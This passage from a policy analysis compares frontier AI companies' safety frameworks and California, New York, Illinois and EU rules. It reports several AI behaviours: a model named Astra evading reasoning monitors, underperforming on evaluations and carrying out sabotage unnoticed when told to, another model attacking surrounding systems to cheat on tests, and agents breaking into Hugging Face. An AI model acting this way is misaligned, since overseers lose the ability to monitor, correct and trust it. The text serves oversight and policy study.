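The commitment nevertheless seems to have had an effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the framework. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI might have ordered it even without a framework.

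OpenAI also restricted access to Astra, at first letting only a limited group of testers use the model's full hacking ability (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). For everyone else, it relied on several layers of protection, including the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers had to stop the rest, about one request in twelve.

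OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what had happened at Hugging Face. It gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

However, OpenAI released Astra, its most capable hacking model, knowing that one of the safeguards had become less reliable. The company's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came from tests in which it had asked for evasion, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

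### What if a rival is less careful?

In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause it had added in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rationale is based on marginal risk. If a rival's public model gives novices detailed help with a weapon and refuses nothing, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's strict refusals would then inconvenience biologists while preventing few attacks.

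Before relaxing anything, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition limits a race to the bottom, because if two companies both followed it, neither could drop below the other's level. But both could lower their safeguards toward those of a third company that had hardly any, as long as they judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

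Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' dangerous models already pose. The framework does not apply the competitor clause's conditions to this routine judgment.

Anthropic's policy had contained an escape clause from the beginning. Williams and Freund trace how it grew.

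| Version | What would have to happen | Effect on the company's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop | Anthropic might loosen them |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower them, while pressing the US government to regulate |
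| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower them, under the conditions above |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Rivals adopt stronger safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic raises them from a lower starting point |

The largest change in substance came in 2024. The first version of the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause described a situation close to a war. The second required only that a competitor have a similar model with weaker protection, which is common in this industry. From then on, the promise depended on how Anthropic's rivals behaved.

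### What version 3.0 changed

The escape clause was in a footnote, and few readers would have guessed it existed from how Anthropic described its policy. In May 2025, seven months after broadening the clause, Anthropic still called the policy a "commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic previously started from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from the ASL-3 protections it already has. Security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights became a recommendation for the whole industry, as did the duty to argue that automated research is safe. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in operation, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. In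 April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why Anthropic went ahead with them. It covers models used only inside the company if they could add significant risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress.

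### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The old policy also implied very demanding safeguards for later levels. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thinks protecting model weights against state-backed thieves in the near term could mean pausing for years.

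This is a good argument against an open-ended pause if one accepts that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, but a much weaker argument against a short pause. In February 2026 Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and still released the model in early September. The delay was too short and too closely connected with the Hugging Face breach to refute him, but it suggests that a company could have kept a promise to delay for a limited time while it finished a safeguard it knew how to build.

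The second reason is that the old rules distorted judgment. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, everyone involved had a motive to find that it had not. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure of this kind, although he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The determination about Opus 4.6 shows how the pressure could arise, since the company had to make a subjective judgment and one answer would have imposed a burdensome duty.

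Two ways to get more honest findings are to remove the penalty and to have somebody else make the findings. People have a motive to understate their income on tax returns, and governments respond with audits instead of making the tax optional. Anthropic argues that no well-established organization can yet review its risk assessments. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create one by committing to work with it.

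Anthropic's remaining reason is what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". A company may be unable to show that a model's risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. If it paused as soon as it could not show that the risk was low, it would have little evidence to persuade governments or competitors to join it. Karnofsky expects that such a pause would look like a false alarm and would help rivals raise money and recruit staff.

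The evidence on biological risk is ambiguous, but Anthropic acted on ambiguous evidence in May 2025, when the safeguards were ready and imposed little burden. By 2026, the next set of safeguards was more burdensome. Evidence about hacking can be clearer than evidence about biology. OpenAI could publish concrete evidence about Astra's hacking within weeks, so a hacking threshold can give a company a persuasive case for wider action, but Anthropic's policy doesn't have one.

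### Objections to the change

Many readers thought that Anthropic had broken a promise, and the organizers of a statement against the company in November 2026 still held the change against it. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to keep it. The policy had always allowed amendments, and the company had not reached a point where the old text clearly required a pause. Williams and Freund nevertheless find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. This complaint is more serious than the charge of a broken promise, because people who decided how far to trust Anthropic, or whether to work there, may have relied on the prominent sentence and never seen the footnote.

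Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and later invoked its escape clause. It would then have had to declare that rivals were near a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and to take that case to the US government. Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have been alarmed, and fears that other developers would have learned to scrap promises that became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own extra risk was small. They conclude that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not have honored. They are probably right about that narrow choice, but they also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

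They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic's example, but so far there is little sign of this. Meta's framework of April 2026 still makes further development of a dangerous model conditional on validated safeguards, and OpenAI cited its own framework when it slowed Astra in August. OpenAI's promised revision will be a better test, because the company will be rewriting its promise to halt just after learning what it must give up to keep it. Other companies could also copy Anthropic's Risk Reports, but in March 2026 Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed as systematically.

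The objection that companies grade themselves has held up best. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 might have crossed a threshold and that Opus 4.6 had not, and OpenAI decided both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. The Roadmap has the same weakness. Within six weeks Anthropic announced that it had met its goals of launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Neither shows that a model is safer. Meeting a goal such as finding more jailbreaks than hundreds of outside testers have found would at least be a measurable result.

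Both companies have since given outsiders a larger role. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report, even when the policy does not require one, and to approve the reviewer. The Trust is, however, part of Anthropic's governance. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring at OpenAI's premises. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision on releases.

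## Independent studies of the frameworks and of compliance

Most outsiders lack the kind of access that OpenAI gave those four organizations. They can still grade what a company has written, or look for public evidence that it did what it promised.

METR compared twelve frameworks in the simplest way, by counting how many of nine elements each contains. Six of them (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine, while Cohere's contains only four. This method counts vague and firm promises equally.

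### Grading the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve documents on how much they commit each company to do. The six companies whose frameworks include all of METR's elements scored between 18 and 34 percent.

The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and sorted them into four areas:

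- Identification covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could cause harm.
- Analysis covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is too dangerous or a safeguard too weak.
- Treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and monitoring.
- Governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the public learns.

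A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention and 100 on one where it met the highest standard, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A company that said it "will" do something scored higher than one that said it "may consider" it. The researchers weighted the criteria within each area by how important they judged them to be, and counted the four areas equally.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
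|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
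| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt risk committees and audits like those in banking or aviation but mostly haven't. In analysis, even the combined best reaches only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. The 54 percent may be a somewhat optimistic target, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best provision came from a company outside the leading five, and a promise is easier to make when a company's models are nowhere near dangerous.

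The frameworks did comparatively well on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. OpenAI, for example, says how large a harm counts as severe but not what probability of such a harm it would accept. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

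These results also show how little readers can learn from METR's count. METR credits all twelve companies with some provision for accountability, but seven of them scored zero on internal audit and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both lost points. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would review its decisions, while the revised one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained its changes.

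### How much depends on the graders

Anthropic's narrow lead comes entirely from governance. In an average of only the other three areas, OpenAI comes first with 33 percent, Anthropic second with 29 percent, and G42 drops from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose to measure a young industry against industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore does not mean that its framework is a third as good as it could reasonably be. The ranking also depends on the method. Their study put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

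Careful readers can disagree on even fairly plain questions about a framework. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, while Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 percent for its policy on halting, the same score as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, because xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and see how the results change.

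A larger limitation is that they scored what each document said without checking whether it was true. Amazon scored highest on security, with 74 percent, because it spent nearly three pages describing its encryption and other controls, but nobody checked whether the controls work. A company could also score well for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies can also ignore what they wrote. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a report on the model. A high score is therefore evidence that a company has made a clear commitment, which is useful for holding it to account later, but not that the risk has fallen. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, and version 3.0 has since removed the commitment to pause.

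### Could companies share the same thresholds?

A company's framework can score well even if nobody can compare its thresholds with a rival's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out common floors for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These are minimum thresholds, measured the same way everywhere, at which every company would have to add safeguards, though any company could set a stricter one. They used Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, so their comparison leaves out the Tracked levels the company added in 2026.

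In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger. But OpenAI considers what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm it would cause, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

Two models from April 2026 illustrate this mismatch. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy required nothing for the stronger model. Anthropic still did not release Mythos freely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it was one of the systems that companies judged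 too consequential to release without robust restrictions.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger safeguards once its success rate on this simulation is distinguishable from zero, using a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen beforehand. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the statistical method they name, one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end of a 95 percent interval at about 0.25 percent, and a single success would always trigger the safeguards. That may still be a sensible rule, since a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

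The researchers also estimate the harm that a model like Mythos could do if anyone could use it. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. The total is about $68 billion a year. To bring it below $1 billion, a company would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. The figures are illustrative because most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses. They also leave out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. The proposed floor does not depend on these estimates.

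All three companies' lower thresholds for biology describe help for people with modest skills or resources, but the companies may still make different decisions under similar wording. Anthropic wrote that its upper biological threshold, taken literally, describes significant help that "many models already" provide, and that it would probably revise the text.

The researchers conclude that they cannot yet set a usable biological floor. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, including planning, acquiring the agent, preparing it and releasing it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a model raises the chance of good planning from 40 to 80 percent, but an attacker has only one chance in 10,000 of getting through the rest. The overall chance doubles from 0.004 to 0.008 percent, which is still tiny. Their eventual floor would therefore require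 something like a doubling that comes mainly from the later, practical stages, but existing tests mostly cover the early ones. In Anthropic's own trials, protocols that people wrote with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. The ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the whole pattern could be noise.

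Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for automated research are closer than they look. Anthropic refers to AI progress at double the usual speed over a year, and OpenAI to five times the usual speed for "several months". A year at double speed produces 12 months of extra progress, as do three months at five times the usual speed. Google DeepMind asks only whether progress is "substantially accelerating".

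Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version as the floor, with a minimum of three months, and measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of this index in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 after 134 days. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos did not cross the proposed floor, which detects a sudden jump well but a long, steady acceleration poorly. Progress could continue at this pace for years without crossing the floor, even though one year would be more than enough to meet Anthropic's test of doubled speed.

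Outsiders could check the cyber and research floors today, at least roughly. No organization yet has the power to make companies respect them.

### The White House commitments

Studies of conduct examine whether companies did what they said they would. The largest study covers eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024.

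The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for all the kinds of risk named in the commitment. Security was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero for protecting model weights.

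The eleven companies' zeros mean that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the companies left their weights unprotected. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the eleven mostly use other companies' models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators based on public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone break in.

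High scores can mislead as well. The average for labeling AI-made images and audio was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The wording of the commitments also left much to the scorers' judgment. Two researchers separately scored every item and disagreed on almost a quarter before the team settled the final scores.

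The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what each company did before it signed, or what similar companies did without signing.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because a published framework should be possible to find. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept this promise, including all three Chinese ones. Stelling and colleagues name only six. The difference appears to be IBM and Samsung, which had published related documents that may or may not count as frameworks.

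The companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by early 2025, so failing to publish one does break a promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026.

The other Seoul promises are harder to test. The closest measure for the thresholds of intolerable risk is Stelling and colleagues' score for risk tolerance, on which Meta did best with 22 percent. Unless a company reveals both how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, outsiders cannot check whether it has kept its promise to hold back a model that exceeds those thresholds.

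### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes grades that cover both companies' documents and their conduct. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew. These are the overall grades and the grades for the two areas most relevant here.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Testing and risk assessment |
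|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI also scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' study, but this supports the institute's results less strongly than it seems to, because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also has a stake in some of what it measures. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree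 it can be done safely.

The institute could not examine how companies protect their model weights, and it had to assume that their official reports were true. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy as well as bad practice. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh the first time it did not return the survey. But the reviewers also found large gaps in its published testing, including a lack of any data on automated research.

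The most widely noticed finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The criticism fits Anthropic best. OpenAI and Meta still had written promises to halt, and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra a month after the Index appeared. The reviewers had good reason to worry about clauses that let companies lower their standards when rivals do, but companies that weaken their written commitments do not always act less cautiously.

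The institute found that no company had run trials with human volunteers to see how much the flagship model that the institute examined would help someone do harm, although Anthropic had run such trials on earlier models. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid their outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with its own use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. Internal use before release can be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were using an unreleased model.

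## How laws use and depart from company frameworks

Before California passed SB 53, a company that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, added a legal penalty (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that some companies disclosed too little. It therefore required the largest companies to have frameworks and let them write most of the content.

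New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus. The European Union started from a general legal duty to assess and reduce severe risks, and its Code of Practice offers a company framework as one way to meet that duty. By December 2026, only the Californian and European rules were in force.

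### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Because the threshold is fixed, a company remains a frontier developer even if its rivals' models become far more advanced. The act does not cover a company that matches a frontier developer's model while using less computing power than the threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

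The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it would not need a framework.

A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models used internally. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside assessors were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any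 assessment of risks from internal use, every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

The duty to "comply with" the framework gives a company's own promises legal force. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards of every new model before release. If it skips the test for one model, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can change the promise if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could drop the test, release the model and announce the change a few weeks later.

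The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Some duties do not depend on what a company has promised. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for addressing these risks who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

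### What companies must report

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, leads to actual harm.
- Developers or users lose control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury as a result.
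- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out some events that a government would presumably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to injury or catastrophic harm.

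The same problem arises with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below the catastrophic level, OpenAI had to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way described in the last item. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

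### How California defines catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
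- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

The act also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. Some companies' frameworks allow that kind of argument about marginal risk.

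Under SB 53, the state sets the harm threshold, and the company sets the capability thresholds and chooses the safeguards. The law does not prohibit companies from releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. In *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), Stanford Law School contrasts this with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have prohibited some releases.

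### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and covers the same ten subjects. As under SB 53, the state sets the harm threshold but leaves companies to set the capability thresholds.

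The differences mostly make New York's law stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. These developers cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

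Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits. The act also uses California's harm threshold. It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

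Under the senate-passed text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports material departures from the law's requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must check whether it did, but does not have to decide whether the framework's thresholds are low enough to protect the public.

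### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

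Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still show by some other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

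The Code gives companies less freedom than the American laws do. A signatory must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It could not leave out cyberattacks, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does. Its framework must be "state-of-the-art", justify the company's risk tiers, describe the safeguards for each and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached.

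At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. They give the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of adopting or updating it, but publish only a summary, and only where necessary. This may explain why the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Mistral in mid-2026, even though Mistral had signed the Code.

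European law sets no number of deaths or amount of damage. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Code requires them to set and justify "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk they identify.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
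| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Harm threshold | Set by the state: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same | Same | No number |
| Capability thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company | Set by the company | Set by the company, which must justify them |
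| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside check on compliance | No audit required | No audit required | Annual independent audit | AI Office can demand documents and access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

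### Two incidents under three definitions

Suppose a frontier model gives a terrorist expert-level help in making a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. In a separate incident, an AI agent working without human supervision carries out a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property and kills nobody.

| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's voluntary framework | Anthropic's plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
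| 200 deaths | Catastrophic: four times the line | Not severe: a tenth of 2,000 deaths, the lowest reading of "thousands" | Probably not catastrophic |
| $3 billion in damage | Catastrophic: three times the line | Not severe: 1.5% of $200 billion, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions" | Probably not catastrophic |

Anthropic gives no number, so people could argue about either case, but neither incident would threaten humanity's survival or destabilize global systems.

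Whether SB 53 covers a harm also depends on how it happens. If gunmen killed 200 people after planning their attack with a chatbot, the law's definition would not cover it, because the model had not helped with a listed weapon, acted on its own or escaped control. If a criminal gang directed the model at every step of the cyberattack, the model would not have acted without human oversight. Much of the $3 billion might also be lost business, and it is unclear whether that counts as loss of property. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers economic damage more generally, and its High level for hacking includes models that help human attackers. For cyberattacks, California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but its definition is narrower in some respects.

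SB 53's lower threshold increases what companies must assess and disclose. A framework that dealt only with harm to thousands of people would not satisfy the act. If an employee responsible for these risks reasonably believed that a model could help someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, the act would protect them in reporting it as a specific and substantial danger.

OpenAI's compliance framework has a lower harm threshold than its voluntary one, but this does not mean that SB 53 requires stronger safeguards. The compliance framework's upper two tiers for hacking and for biological weapons repeat the voluntary High and Critical levels almost word for word, so the lower threshold does not change what a model must be able to do to reach a higher tier.

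A company that sets a higher threshold may still care about smaller disasters. For example, the model that helped the terrorist could reach OpenAI's High level, which sets no minimum number of victims.

SB 53 also sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. An attack that kills 200 people meets the act's harm threshold, but the act does not specify whether a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to such an attack is material.

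### Why companies publish a second framework

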